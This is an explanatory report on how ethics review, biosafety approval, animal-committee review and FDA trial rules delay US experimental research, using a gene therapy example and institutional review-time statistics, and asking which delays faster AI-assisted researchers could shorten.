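# Ethics review, biosafety approval and trial regulation as delays on experimental science

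## Which experiments need permission, and what the waiting consists of

In most countries, a scientist who wants to test a new drug on people, operate on animals or alter a dangerous virus must first get permission from someone outside the research team. This may be a committee at the scientist's university, a government agency or the hospital that treats the patients. An approval step is a point at which the research may not lawfully or contractually continue until the outsider agrees. Most of these steps date from the second half of the twentieth century, and several followed a scandal.

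Countries name and arrange the steps differently, but an American gene therapy has to go through nearly all of them, so it is a useful example. Suppose a university team wants to treat an inherited disease in which patients lack a working copy of one gene. The team packs a working copy into an adeno-associated virus (AAV), a small virus not known to cause disease, which carries the gene into the patient's cells. The treatment works on cells in a dish. Getting from there to a first patient is complicated enough that a public-private partnership, the Bespoke Gene Therapy Consortium, wrote a manual for it, the *BGTC Regulatory Playbook Version 1.0* (2024).

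### From the mouse to the first patient

An institutional animal care and use committee (IACUC) must approve most US research on vertebrate animals before it starts. The chief executive of the research facility appoints the committee's members under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)* rule. Congress passed the first animal welfare law in 1966 in response to press reports of stolen pets sold to laboratories. It made the committees compulsory in 1985, after exposés of two primate laboratories.

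These mice will receive an engineered virus, so an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) must also approve the experiment. In 1975, biologists who had recently learned to splice genes between species met at Asilomar in California to discuss how to contain what they made. The following year, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued the Guidelines that led to these committees. An IBC reviews the laboratory work first. According to NIH, an IBC must also approve the later trial, looking at how staff will handle the product and whether patients might shed it. A doctor who treats a single patient under the Food and Drug Administration's expanded access rules can skip that second review.

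Before the team can dose anyone, the trial's sponsor (the company or institution responsible for it) must file an investigational new drug application (IND) with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the drug regulator. Congress gave the FDA firmer control over tests on people in the drug amendments of 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. The amendments also required manufacturers to prove that their drugs work.

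There is no standard list of animal studies for a gene therapy, according to NIH's *Regulatory Knowledge Guide for Cell and Gene Therapies* (2024). The team has to show how the treatment works, which dose to use, how long the gene stays active, and whether the vector provokes the immune system or inserts itself into the genome. It can ask the FDA for informal advice early on, and for a more formal "pre-IND" meeting before submitting its investigational new drug (IND) application. The IND takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order to delay or suspend the trial. The FDA then lets the trial proceed but does not call this "approval", according to the Cancer Consortium's *FDA Submission FAQ*.

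An institutional review board (IRB), which other countries call a research ethics committee, judges whether a trial treats its participants properly. It reads the protocol (the study's written plan) and the consent form. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service studied hundreds of Black men with syphilis in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, and left them untreated even after penicillin became the standard cure. The outcry led to the National Research Act of 1974, which gave such boards a basis in law.

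The last step is a contract between the sponsor and each hospital, which settles who pays for which scan, who is liable for an injury and who may publish the data. A hospital will not open the trial until the contract is signed. This step did not arise from a single event, and no safety law sets how long it takes.

The table shows what each step has to wait for.

| Approval step | Who decides | What must exist first | What can run alongside |
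|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse studies | Animal committee | Animal protocol | Biosafety review of the laboratory work |
| Laboratory work with the vector | Biosafety committee | Description of the vector and its containment | Animal committee review |
| Trial application (IND) | FDA | Animal results, manufacturing data, trial protocol | Ethics review, site biosafety review and contracts, where the institution allows it |
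| Ethics review | IRB | Trial protocol and consent form | The FDA's 30 days, where the institution allows it |
| Biosafety at the trial site | Biosafety committee | Trial protocol | Ethics review, where the institution allows it |
| Contracts and budget | Sponsor and hospital | A nearly final protocol | All the trial reviews |

The trial application unavoidably depends on the animal results, but local policy determines most of the other dependences in the table. Federal rules fix the end point. NIH (2021), in a brochure for investigators, forbids enrolment in a gene transfer trial until the site's biosafety committee and every relevant regulator have cleared it. The FDA counts recruitment, consent and screening as the start of the trial, as the trade publication CenterWatch explains, so a team cannot save time by recruiting patients early.

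Up to that point, a team could do much of the work in parallel. UC San Diego's *IND & IDE Submissions* page tells researchers that the ethics application and the IND are based on the same finished protocol, so a team can submit both on the same day. Advarra, a company that runs review boards for hire, confirms in *How the IND 30-day Hold Impacts Clinical Trial Activities* that sponsors may apply to a board before or after the IND takes effect.

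Some institutions choose to require approvals in sequence, but the order varies. According to NIH's *Research with FDA regulated Drugs or Biologics*, NIH's own ethics board will not review a study that needs an IND until the IND is in effect. The University of Virginia uses the opposite order in procedures dated February 2021. A trial designed by one of its own investigators goes to the biosafety committee, then to the ethics board, then to the FDA, and then waits out the 30 days. For a company's trial, the university allows the biosafety and ethics applications to be submitted together. Because the two institutions put ethics review and the IND in opposite orders, neither order can be scientifically necessary.

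Parallel review shortens the wait, but reviewers may have to repeat some of their work, so there is still a case for seeking approvals one at a time. When an ethics board changes a protocol that the FDA already has, the sponsor must send the change to the FDA as an amendment. If the FDA objects to a protocol that a board has already approved, the board may have to review it again.

Federal rules have sometimes also required reviews to happen in a set order. From 2000, NIH required its national advisory committee on recombinant DNA to finish reviewing a gene therapy trial before the local biosafety committee could approve it. In 2019, NIH ended the separate national review, which it considered duplicative. By then, only 1% of protocols still qualified for that review under criteria NIH had tightened in 2016.

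### Five kinds of waiting

The delays along this route differ in what causes them, and so in what could shorten them.

A legal waiting period is a number of days set by a law or rule. The clearest example is the 30 days after the FDA receives an investigational new drug application (IND). The Code of Federal Regulations allows the FDA to let a trial start sooner, but the sponsor cannot shorten the wait by submitting a better application. If the FDA has not responded by the end of the 30 days, the trial can begin. After a clinical hold, the FDA must answer the sponsor's complete response within 30 calendar days, but the sponsor must wait for notice that the hold is lifted even if the FDA misses that deadline.

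An application in a reviewer queue waits because the reviewers are busy or the committee has not yet met. Sponsors often wait up to 60 days for a pre-IND meeting, according to *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), a reform plan from the US health department, and the meeting itself takes up very little of that time.

A revision round is one cycle in which reviewers ask for changes and the applicant answers, so the researchers control only part of the time it takes. For example, an ethics board might want the consent form to describe the risk of liver damage in plainer words. The team rewrites the paragraph and the board reads it again. A round with one reviewer can lead to a round with another. At UVA, every amendment to a gene therapy protocol goes to the biosafety committee and then to the ethics board.

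The fourth kind of waiting is negotiation between institutions. HHS reports that agreeing on a trial budget takes from a couple of weeks to several months. The two sides spend this time bargaining over terms rather than reviewing anything, and frequent changes to the protocol can reopen what they had settled.

The fifth is the reserved human decision, which the rules require named people, or a quorum of them, to make. Unless a study qualifies for a lighter procedure, a US ethics board must review it at a convened meeting with a majority of members present. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires that at least one member present have mainly nonscientific concerns and that a majority of those present vote in favour. Biosafety committees have even less flexibility, because they may not currently delegate a review to one member or a few. NIH (2026) has proposed allowing such delegation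 for listed classes of lower-risk work, as part of a draft policy that would replace all of the 1976 Guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) took responses on the draft until October 19.

These kinds of waiting overlap. The vote may take ten minutes, but a board that needs a quorum meets on set dates, so decisions reserved for the full board form a queue, and a revision that has to go back to the board joins the queue again.

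A delay is fixed, in the sense that matters for AI, if its length does not depend on how fast the researchers think or write. We can therefore sort the five kinds of waiting by whether each would get shorter if the researchers thought a hundred times faster.

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) divided biomedical research into nine tasks and estimated that future AI might speed up physical work by as much as 25 times and cognitive work by as much as 100 times. They classed "Ethics approval & permits" as cognitive, although they also described it as currently the most human-centred of the nine. Even in their most advanced scenario, where AI prepares the documents and predicts which approvals a project will need, people check the result and sign it off. The cognitive label fits the paperwork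 well enough, but not a 30-day period set by federal regulation or the wait for a hospital lawyer who has forty other contracts to review, so the speed-up estimated for cognitive work cannot simply be applied to the whole task.

### How to measure a delay

Two accurate reports about the same committee can give very different figures if one counts hours of work and the other counts calendar days. If a researcher spends ten hours on a form, the reviewers spend three hours reading it and the answer comes after forty days, the approval took thirteen hours of work and delayed the project by forty days. Staff surveys tend to count the hours, which don't show how long a patient waits for a trial.

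Mean approval times can also mislead. If five applications take 20, 25, 30, 35 and 240 days, the median (the middle value) is 30 days, but the mean is 70, longer than four of the five applicants waited. Approval times are often skewed this way because a few applications are badly delayed and none can take less than zero days, so a mean reported without a median or a spread is a poor guide to the typical wait.

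Reported review times also depend on whose time is counted. A committee may stop its clock whenever it returns an application to the applicant. If a protocol spends 30 days with the committee and 45 with the researcher, the committee can report 30 days and the researcher 75.

HHS's best-known figure has two of these problems. HHS puts the average time from requesting a pre-IND meeting to submitting the IND at 380 days, with a range of almost 700 days, but gives no median. Sponsors presumably spend most of that time making the product and testing it in animals, so the figure mainly measures preparation, and only a small part of it is waiting for the FDA. Regulation indirectly causes some of the preparation. HHS argues that sponsors misunderstand what a first trial requires and run studies they could have left for later. This delays the first trial, but the time is spent on experiments, so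 it doesn't fit any of the five kinds of waiting.

The critical path is the chain of steps that sets a project's total duration. Suppose FDA review takes 30 days, ethics review 60 and contracts 150, and all three start on the same day. The trial can open after 150 days, so the contracts are the critical path. Halving the ethics review would not open the trial any sooner. A rule that made the ethics board wait for the FDA would not delay it either, since the two reviews in sequence take only 90 days. But if the hospital cut its contracts to 60 days, the same rule would delay the trial by a month, from day 60 to day 90.

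Evidence that one committee has become faster therefore doesn't establish that research starts sooner. HHS's other headline figure is that ethics approval, contracts and other requirements can add as much as 13 months after the application. That is a maximum, and it combines all the steps, so we can't tell from it which ones delayed the first patient.

### Research that needs no permission

Much of science requires none of these steps. Mathematicians don't need approval to attempt a proof, and most work in computing and theoretical physics doesn't need it either. In much of laboratory chemistry and materials science, safety rules govern how people store and handle substances, but no outside committee approves each experiment.

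Within biology and medicine, the line between experiments that need permission and those that don't is less clear. Fruit flies and nematode worms are not vertebrates, so experiments on them don't need the animal committee's approval, though engineering their genes may require biosafety review. The NIH Guidelines bind institutions that receive NIH funding, so they may not apply to a private company that receives none. Some trials of drugs already on the market need no IND if they meet conditions such as not raising the risk to participants, but they still need approval from an ethics board. NIH's draft policy would remove genetically modified plants from biosafety review and add natural microbes that cause human disease.

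Whether an experiment needs permission depends more on what it involves than on which department runs it. A computer scientist may need an ethics board's approval to study identifiable patient records. A biologist can design gene therapies on a computer without permission, but testing one in a mouse requires approvals.

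## Ethics committee review of research on people

The same institutional review board (IRB) may review a psychologist's questionnaire, a search through old medical records and a gene therapy trial. Researchers also return to the board to renew approvals or change approved studies. In November 2024, the boards at Mount Sinai, a hospital system and medical school in New York, received 98 new studies, 196 renewal requests and 469 requests for changes, according to Mount Sinai's *IRB Monthly Dashboard* (2024).

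### Two sets of federal rules

Many federal departments share the Common Rule, which covers research they conduct or pay for. The FDA's own rules cover tests of the drugs, devices and other products it regulates, whoever pays. An NIH-funded trial of a new drug therefore has to satisfy both sets of rules, while a company paying to test its own drug has to satisfy only the FDA's. A privately funded survey may fall under neither, although many universities have their ethics board review it anyway.

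In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress told the FDA to bring its rules closer to the Common Rule. *Inching Toward Harmonization* (2024), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes how the agency has done so one piece at a time. The two still differ on studies at several hospitals, where the Common Rule generally requires the US sites to rely on a single board and the FDA's rules only allow it.

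### From submission to approval

The researcher fills in an application and attaches the protocol, the consent form and anything else participants will see, such as advertisements. Staff in the IRB office then check these for gaps and contradictions. According to Brigham Young University's *Types of Reviews*, a study there that needs full board review cannot go on a meeting agenda until the researcher has addressed every point the staff raised.

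The office also sorts the application into one of three levels of review. Research is exempt if it fits certain low-risk categories, such as many anonymous surveys. At BYU, the IRB still has to confirm that a study qualifies as exempt, which takes a week or two. Expedited review is for studies with little risk that don't qualify as exempt. *Reducing the Time for IRB Reviews* (2017) gives the example of collecting biological samples, such as saliva, noninvasively. One or two members can approve these studies without a meeting. Riskier research, including nearly every trial of a new drug, goes to the full board.

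Other offices may have to review the study too. A radiation safety committee looks at extra scans, a scientific committee at the design, and another office at the researchers' financial conflicts of interest. In a coverage analysis, billing staff work out which parts of a trial the hospital may charge to Medicare or another insurer and which the sponsor must pay for. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) examined 807 trials of drugs and devices at five University of California campuses. Of these, 691 needed a coverage analysis, 457 a scientific review, 410 a radiation review and 118 a biosafety review. Each campus decides whether these reviews happen before the IRB's review or alongside it.

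At the meeting, the members discuss the study and vote. They can approve it, reject it, put it off to a later meeting or approve it on condition that the researcher makes changes. Many of the changes are small. Relias Media's *Real-Time IRB Process Reduces Turnaround by 71%* gives an example from Ryan Spellecy, who directs research protections at the Medical College of Wisconsin, of an application that planned to enrol 30 people when its consent form said 40. Correcting the form used to take a week or two, because the team had up to a week to fix the number and the IRB then had to process the new version. UMKC's *2017 Turn-around Time Report* (2017), from the University of Missouri–Kansas City, similarly estimates that each round of changes can add a week after the researcher has replied.

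Once the board approves a study, the researcher needs further approval to change the protocol, except to remove an immediate danger to participants. At Mount Sinai, in the first eleven months of 2024, amendments that needed full-board review took a median of 36 days, compared with 6 days for those that qualified for expedited review. The study can usually continue under the old protocol during the review. The wait matters most when the study can't progress without the change, for example because its entry criteria exclude too many patients.

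### How long a review takes

The table gives median calendar days from submission to approval for new studies.

| Where and when | Exempt | Expedited | Full board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston University Medical Campus, third quarter of 2026 | 7 | 5 | 22 |
| UT Southwestern, December 2023 to December 2024 (lowest and highest monthly median) | 9–25 | 24–51 | 38–85 |
| Mount Sinai, January to November 2024 | Not listed | 63 | 59 |
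| Five University of California campuses, 2014 (drug and device trials only) | – | – | 66–75.5, depending on the trial's phase |

The Boston figures come from Boston University Medical Campus' *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) and show how fast an ordinary university board can be. However, they cover only nine full-board studies, the slowest of which took 109 days. Medians like these can change quickly. UT Southwestern's *New Study Median Turnaround Time* gives a median for full-board review at the Dallas medical centre of 38 days in August 2024 and 85 days two months later. *Reducing the Time for IRB Reviews* cites a national median of 39 days for full review in 2015, from the main accreditor of research protection programmes.

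Universities also differ in which days they count as review time. The University at Buffalo's *Median IRB Review Times* counts every day from submission to final approval, including days the researcher spends preparing answers. UC San Diego set its reviewers a goal of approving 80% of expedited studies within 7 days. Its *Expedited Review* (2024) starts counting only after the staff check, so a study could spend three weeks with the staff and still meet the goal.

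The University of California medians are probably too low, because Caligiuri and colleagues counted only trials that the boards both received and approved in 2014. A trial submitted in October counted only if approval took less than about three months, so slow trials are more likely to be missing. The median fell from 103 days in the first quarter of the study to 62 in the third, which Caligiuri and colleagues presented as evidence that monthly feedback to the boards worked. Some of that fall could have come from how they selected the trials, since those submitted later in the year had to be approved faster to be counted.

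Expedited review is not reliably faster than full board review. At Mount Sinai it took slightly longer, and an older survey found the same. Elaine Larson and colleagues wanted to survey intensive care nurses and combine their answers with hospital and Medicare records, and 68 hospitals took part. *A survey of IRB process in 68 U.S. hospitals* (2004), summarised in the trade article *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials*, reports that review took a median of 30 days at hospitals that used expedited review and 25 at those that sent the study to the full board. Marjorie Speers, who then ran the accrediting association, suggested that a hospital may have only a couple of people doing expedited reviews, each with a large workload, and that a member deciding alone may be less confident than a whole board.

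### Where the days go

US federal rules set no minimum or maximum time for IRB review. Almost all of the wait is time spent in queues, revision rounds and side reviews.

Meeting schedules alone can delay a study by weeks. Marshall University's *Protocol Flow Chart* (2019) requires researchers to submit everything for a full-board study 30 days before the next scheduled meeting. If such a board meets once a month, an application finished on a random day waits an average of about 15 days for the next deadline and another 30 for the meeting, so about a month and a half passes before the board votes, even if the application needs no changes.

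Boston University Medical Campus separates the time a study spends with the IRB office from the time it spends with the researcher. The median full-board study spent 21 days with the office and 1 day with the researcher, so instant replies from researchers would shorten the typical review by about a day. A few studies would gain far more, since one expedited study spent 101 days with the researcher. In a survey of researchers covering 92 studies from the first half of 2026, 91% agreed that the review time was acceptable.

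The California data divide the time differently, at the committee's first review. The median phase 3 trial (a large, late-stage test of whether a treatment works) spent 23.5 days with the staff before that review and 42 days between it and approval. The committee had already met once by then, so most of the 42 days must have gone on revisions and waiting for the committee to look again. Trials funded by private foundations got through the staff check fastest, in a median of 15 days, but then spent 60 days in committee, longer than those with commercial or federal funding. This may be because a quick staff check leaves more problems for the committee to find, but Caligiuri and colleagues did not test this.

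Approval times also differ between committees. Fifteen committees reviewed the 205 multisite phase 3 trials studied by Caligiuri and colleagues. Three of them took a median of 57 days from first review to approval, while the other twelve took a median of 28.5. Those three reviewed 30% of the trials but accounted for 82% of the extreme delays. All fifteen worked under the same federal rules and for the same university system, so the law can't explain the gap. Caligiuri and colleagues suggested as possible causes heavier workloads, members who did not know the field, and members competing to find errors. They also found that trials waited longer where each staff member had more protocols to handle, and less where more of the staff held a professional certificate. They did not measure the quality of the reviews, so the slow committees may have been more careful.

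The side reviews strongly affected approval times. At three campuses, only 15% of trials needed three or more side reviews, and the median approval took 58 days. At the other two, half of the trials needed that many, and the median was 85 days. The gap held even for phase 3 trials at several sites, which suggests that the campuses interpreted similar requirements differently. Trials that needed a biosafety review took a median of 81.5 days in total to approve.

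Some of the delay happens before the board receives an application. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) followed one healthcare improvement study at 14 US sites. Local investigators took an average of 45 days to submit the application, and the boards took an average of 14 days to approve it. Patel and colleagues attributed the slow submissions partly to unclear definitions and differing interpretations of the regulations. The study was low-risk and twelve of the boards expedited it, so the proportions would be different for a drug trial. Still, researchers can spend longer preparing an application than the board spends reviewing it, and a faster writer could reduce that preparation time.

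### Making the changes during the meeting

The Medical College of Wisconsin ran an experiment that removed most of the waiting between rounds of review. In its Real-Time IRB process, the lead researcher and a colleague attend the board's meeting and answer questions. If the board wants a change, the two make it on a computer in the room, and the board approves the corrected study before the meeting ends. The trial's sponsor has to be available by phone, because a company sponsor often has to agree to new wording in a consent form. The extra work adds three to ten minutes to the meeting.

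The team behind the process reported that it cut the total time from submission to approval by 40%. Spellecy told Relias Media that the time fell from 70.6 days to 20 by 2018, a drop of more than 70%. The two figures may cover different periods or sets of studies, and the lower one is the safer estimate.

Even a 40% cut is probably more than other studies could expect. The original rules, in Medical College of Wisconsin's *Real-time IRB Experiment*, admitted only researchers who volunteered and who had got at least three protocols through at the first meeting in the previous two years, so their applications already went smoothly. The college also aimed to give their studies a meeting within 14 to 20 days of submission, so they spent less time waiting for a meeting as well as less time on revisions. It could handle only one such study per meeting, because an extra staff member had to look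 after the visitors. The process was still running in February 2026, but only for projects that a department named as a priority and that had finished their side reviews in advance, according to Medical College of Wisconsin's *Eligibility and Expectations for Real-Time IRB Review* (2026).

Inviting researchers to the meeting does not seem to help by itself. Relias Media's *Study analyzes impact of investigator attendance on IRB review efficiency* describes an earlier comparison that found no apparent difference in efficiency between boards that invited researchers and boards that did not. The gain in Wisconsin more likely came from the early meeting date and from changing the documents and voting again on the same day. Neither required a change in the law or a less thorough review. The college's staff, researchers and sponsors did have to put in extra time to make the reviews faster.

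### Why studies at many sites suffer most

When a study runs at many hospitals and each uses its own board, the boards review the same protocol and often disagree about it. Larson's nursing survey met the criteria for expedited review, but 14 of the 68 hospitals treated it as exempt and 12 sent it to the full board. Approval took one day at the fastest hospital and 303 days at the slowest. Application forms ranged from one to 31 pages, and about a third of the hospitals required the application to name one of their own staff as lead researcher.

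Other studies have found similar variation. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* describes two protocols that 35 boards reviewed after the coordinating centre's board had approved them. The median time to a final decision was 38.5 days, with a range of 0 to 139. The paper also cites a US study of the genetics of cystic fibrosis, in which 24 boards gave the same protocol a full review and 7 expedited it.

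In California, multisite trials got approval significantly faster than other trials, in a median of 63 days, but a quarter of them waited more than 96 days. A trial that needs many approvals at once is more likely to be delayed by at least one board. If a trial needed ten boards that each had a one-in-four chance of taking more than 96 days, and their delays were unrelated, the chance that all ten would finish within that time would be 0.75 to the power of ten, or about 6%. The trial can begin at the hospitals whose boards approve it first, so the first patient may not have to wait, but a trial that needs patients from all ten hospitals will enroll them more slowly. If one board insists on a change to the protocol, the sponsor may also have to take the new version back to the other nine.

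### One board for every site

With a single IRB, one board reviews the protocol for every US site. NIH adopted this policy for the multisite studies it funds, and the revised Common Rule extended it to most federally supported research. These requirements took effect between 2018 and 2020. The regulation, reproduced in eCFR's *Cooperative Research*, requires each US institution to "rely upon approval by a single IRB" for the US part of the work. Departments can grant exceptions. HHS's *Single IRB Exception Determinations* lists one from October 2020 for certain studies during the COVID-19 emergency, so officials evidently did not think a single board was always best.

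The single board replaces repeated reviews of the protocol, but each hospital must first sign a reliance agreement dividing responsibilities between itself and the board. The hospital must also do its own biosafety, radiation and billing reviews and make sure the study complies with state law. SMART IRB, a national platform that NIH supports, offers a standard agreement so that institutions do not have to negotiate a new one for each study.

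The best evidence for central boards comes from before the mandate. In *Assessment of North American clinical research site performance* (2021), Abhinav Goyal and colleagues studied nine heart trials that ran between 2004 and 2017 and found that sites using a central board got regulatory approval faster than sites using a local one. *Observational Study Highlights Differences in IRB Start-Up Times* (2021), a trade report on the paper, cautions that sites still took almost nine months overall to start up, including time for contracts, which often take longer than IRB review. Central boards were also more common in the later trials, so some of their advantage may reflect other changes over those years.

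Commercial boards advertise much shorter times. Advarra's *Reliable IRB Reviews* offers a full-board review of a new multisite protocol within four to five business days, and one or two days to add a site. These are the vendor's own figures, and they cover the time from submission to review, excluding any later revisions. Even so, they suggest that a full-board review doesn't have to take weeks. Commercial boards can afford to meet often because they charge for reviews.

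Results are less encouraging when the hospitals' part of the process is also counted. *Factors Associated with IRB Review Time in a Non-Federally Funded Study* (Lamers-Johnson, Will and colleagues, 2023) tracked 85 sites that joined one study between 2018 and 2020. Because the study had no federal money, sites could use a local review or rely on the single board in several ways. Those that used the SMART IRB agreement had the longest median times. Approval by the single board came 103 days later for sites affiliated with the most research-intensive universities than for other sites, and local sign-off took 91 days longer where the paperwork began in or after February 2019. University offices may have been struggling with new federal requirements that came in during those years. The agreement may not have caused the delays, since large, slow institutions may have been more likely to choose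 it.

Studies that relied on an outside board took longer than those reviewed locally at one institution and less time at another. At Mount Sinai in November 2024, reliance studies took a median of 85 days from submission to the final letter, compared with 50 days for a full review by the hospital's own board. Confirming the reliance arrangement took a median of 35 days. At UT Southwestern, the monthly median for reliance studies ranged from 9 to 45 days and was below the full-board median in every month from December 2023 to December 2024. The two institutions may not be timing quite the same steps, but the Mount Sinai figures show that approval can take months even when a hospital does not have to review the study itself.

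*How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* describes the approval of an observational study of brain injury in countries that organise ethics review differently. Centres that needed only a local board's approval waited a median of 50 days, while those that needed a central board's approval waited 138. Central review was slowest where other centres also needed an extensive local review, with a median of 189 days in one such system. Where one approval covered the whole country and no local review followed, the median was 98 days, which was still longer than for a local board. However, only ten centres in the local group had usable times, and they were in different countries from the rest.

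These studies suggest that a single IRB removes repeated work and some of the risk that one unusual board will delay a site. It saves calendar time only if hospitals quickly confirm that they will rely on it and do not repeat the review under another name. None of the studies compares federally funded trials just before and just after the mandate, so the mandate's average effect on those trials is uncertain.

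### The FDA's proposal for privately funded trials

The federal mandate does not cover trials that companies fund themselves. The FDA's current rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Cooperative research*, allows institutions to share a review but does not require them to. In a trial with dozens of sites, each site may therefore review the same document. HHS argues that this adds delay without a matching benefit to participants.

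On 28 September 2022, the FDA proposed requiring US institutions in a multisite study of an FDA-regulated product to rely on one review board (*Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research*, 2022). The proposal has four exceptions, according to WCG's *FDA's Proposed Rule for Single IRB Review in Cooperative Research* (2025), including studies with special legal requirements and studies of highly specialised products that need local expertise. WCG runs commercial review boards, so it stands to gain from the mandate.

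The public comment period on the FDA's proposed single IRB rule closed in November 2022, but four years later the agency had not issued a final rule. In June 2026, HHS's *Operation Trialblazer* plan said only that the agency was "considering rulemaking". BioCentury's *Tracking FDA’s TrialBlazer reforms* (2026) noted that the formal process can take more than a year. The White House normally reviews significant federal rules before publication. On 21 October 2026, the single IRB rule was not among the 173 items in *Executive Order Review Search Results* (2026), the government's list of those under review.

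The FDA's record suggests that a year would be quick for such a rule. In November 2018 the agency proposed a narrower rule under the same 2016 law, letting boards waive informed consent in some minimal-risk studies, and it finished that rule only around the start of 2024, according to Ropes & Gray. Researchers can't shorten that kind of delay by working faster, and none of the hoped-for savings can begin until it ends.

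The FDA can try some things without a new rule. On 15 September 2026 it launched a pilot programme that pairs drug companies with research institutions to get medicines into human testing sooner (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). HHS wants to use the pilot to encourage earlier ethics reviews, since some boards wait for the IND to take effect before they start. Separately, HHS plans to propose changes to the exempt categories and to IRB oversight, according to the July edition of the *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) by APLU, an association of public universities.

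Companies can already ask every site to accept one ethics board's review, so a mandate would mainly affect the hospitals that refuse. Those hospitals could no longer repeat the ethics review, but they could still take as long as they liked over the reliance paperwork, the side reviews and the contract.

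## Approval of experiments on animals

Experiments on animals often don't need a committee meeting, because US rules let one qualified member of the animal committee (IACUC) approve them, even if they are painful. Most new drug trials, by contrast, have to go before a full ethics board. The rules for animal experiments set no minimum wait, but a new protocol takes about four weeks to approve at one large university and ten to twelve at another.

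### What the committee decides

Two overlapping sets of federal rules govern experiments on animals. The Animal Welfare Act covers species such as dogs, rabbits and monkeys, but not mice and rats bred for research. Public Health Service policy covers every vertebrate in research that NIH funds, so the mice in the gene therapy example fall under the policy alone. The Act's regulations require a committee of at least three people, including a veterinarian with laboratory animal experience and someone with no other tie to the institution. The policy requires at least five members, according to HHS.

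Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an application must state the species and approximate number of animals, and explain why the work needs animals and why it needs that many. It must describe everything the researchers will do to the animals, including how they will limit pain and how they will kill any animals. If a procedure may cause more than slight or momentary pain, the researchers must consult a veterinarian while planning it. They must also describe in writing how they searched for alternatives, because if they could answer the question with cells or a computer model, they would need neither the animals nor the approval. The committee can require changes in how the animals are treated, but it generally has no power under the regulations to dictate the design of the research.

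Every committee member receives a list of the proposed experiments, and any member can insist that the full committee review one of them. To approve it, the committee then needs a majority vote of the members present at a meeting with a quorum. If nobody insists on full review, the chair picks at least one qualified member to decide, a process called designated member review. That member can approve the application, require changes or send it to the full committee, but can't reject it alone. According to the University of Illinois' *Timetable for Protocol Approval*, about 85% of applications there avoid the full committee, so reviewers can start on them as they arrive, while the rest wait for a monthly meeting.

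### One approval, many experiments

An animal protocol usually describes a programme of work. Suppose the committee approves a team's plan to inject up to 300 mice with a range of doses of a gene therapy and then examine their livers. The team can treat one batch, study the results and choose the next dose within that range without further approval. In a 2018 survey by the Council on Governmental Relations (COGR), an association of US research universities, 91% of responding institutions let one protocol cover several species and funding sources.

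The approval has limits because the committee agreed to a particular amount of harm for a particular purpose. NIH's *Guidance on Significant Changes to Animal Activities* (2014) requires a new decision from a designated member or the full committee for changes such as a new species, a new objective, a new lead researcher, more pain, or letting an animal wake up after surgery when the original plan was to kill it under anaesthetic. Staff can handle lesser changes, such as a new team member, and can approve extra animals if the committee has adopted a policy for that. Researchers can use fewer animals without anyone's agreement. A team that thought faster could therefore run many experiments without waiting, but it would also sooner need to make changes that its approval didn't cover.

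The committee must fully review each protocol again at least every three years. The Act's regulations also required a yearly review until APHIS's *AWA Research Facility Registration Updates, Reviews, and Reports* (2021) removed that requirement as redundant. APHIS is the inspection service of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which enforces the Act. Committees and funders can still ask for more frequent reviews. Under Washington University in St. Louis's *Continuing Review Policy* (2019), a protocol expires if the researcher misses a required review, and all work with the animals must stop.

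FASEB, a federation of biological research societies, complained to NIH that three-year reviews don't match grants that last four or five years, and said researchers have to keep animals in a "holding pattern" while they wait for the review to finish. A team can avoid the gap by applying early, but that may mean applying months ahead. The University of California, San Francisco's *FAQs* give 10 to 12 weeks for continuing a protocol, the same as for starting one.

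### How long approval takes

The table compares UCSF and Illinois with two years at Washington University in St. Louis. The Washington University figures come from its *Fiscal Year 2023 IACUC Office Metrics* and the 2026 edition of its *IACUC Metrics*.

| | Washington University, fiscal 2023 | Washington University, fiscal 2026 | UCSF | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | 37 days | 49 days | 10–12 weeks | 28 days |
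| Amendments that a committee member or the full committee reviews | 27 days | 29 days | 2–8 weeks (all but administrative changes) | 26 days |
| Amendments that a veterinarian verifies | 5 days | 5.5 days | Not listed | Not listed |
| Administrative changes | 1.8 days | 2.6 days | 1–2 business days | 2 days |

All three universities work under the same federal rules, so the law can't explain why UCSF takes more than twice as long as Illinois. UCSF tells applicants that the time depends on how clear the application is and how complex the procedures are. The University of Illinois also lists how quickly the researcher answers questions and when the next meeting is. A campus that does more surgery on large animals would probably need longer reviews, but none of the three reports its mix of studies.

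At Washington University, protocols took 12 days longer to approve in fiscal 2026 than in fiscal 2023. The office processed about as many submissions in both years (2,071 in 2023 and 2,082 in 2026), so the volume of applications wasn't the cause. Amendments that went to committee members slowed by only two days, so the problem seems to have been specific to whole protocols. The university gives no reason for the delay, which may have come from fewer staff, more complicated protocols or slower replies from researchers.

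These figures are rougher than the ones for ethics boards. None of the three universities reports a median, though Illinois says new protocols usually take two to six weeks. None separates the days an application spent with reviewers from those it spent with the researcher. The figures also leave out the time spent writing the application and getting any separate approvals, such as the biosafety review that the gene therapy mice need.

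### Changes that a veterinarian can settle

Veterinary verification and consultation is the clearest case of a delay that shrank without a new law. The committee first approves a general policy, such as a list of anaesthetics with acceptable doses for each species. When a researcher later wants to switch to another drug on the list, a veterinarian checks that the change fits the policy and suits the animals in the experiment, and records the consultation. The veterinarian can refer any request to the committee, and must refer any that falls outside the policy.

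NIH set out the method in its 2014 guidance, and the USDA agreed to it. The method covers changes to anaesthesia, pain relief, experimental substances, how animals are killed, and the type, length or number of procedures. A gene therapy team that wanted to take blood weekly instead of monthly might be able to use it if the committee had already approved a policy on blood sampling and the change did not cause the animals more pain.

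At Washington University in St. Louis, such changes took 5.5 days in fiscal 2026, compared with 29 days for amendments sent to a designated member or the full committee. Some of that gap must be because the committee gets the harder cases. The overall figure for amendments was 12 days. If these figures are means, only about a third of amendments can have gone through committee review, so most took the faster routes.

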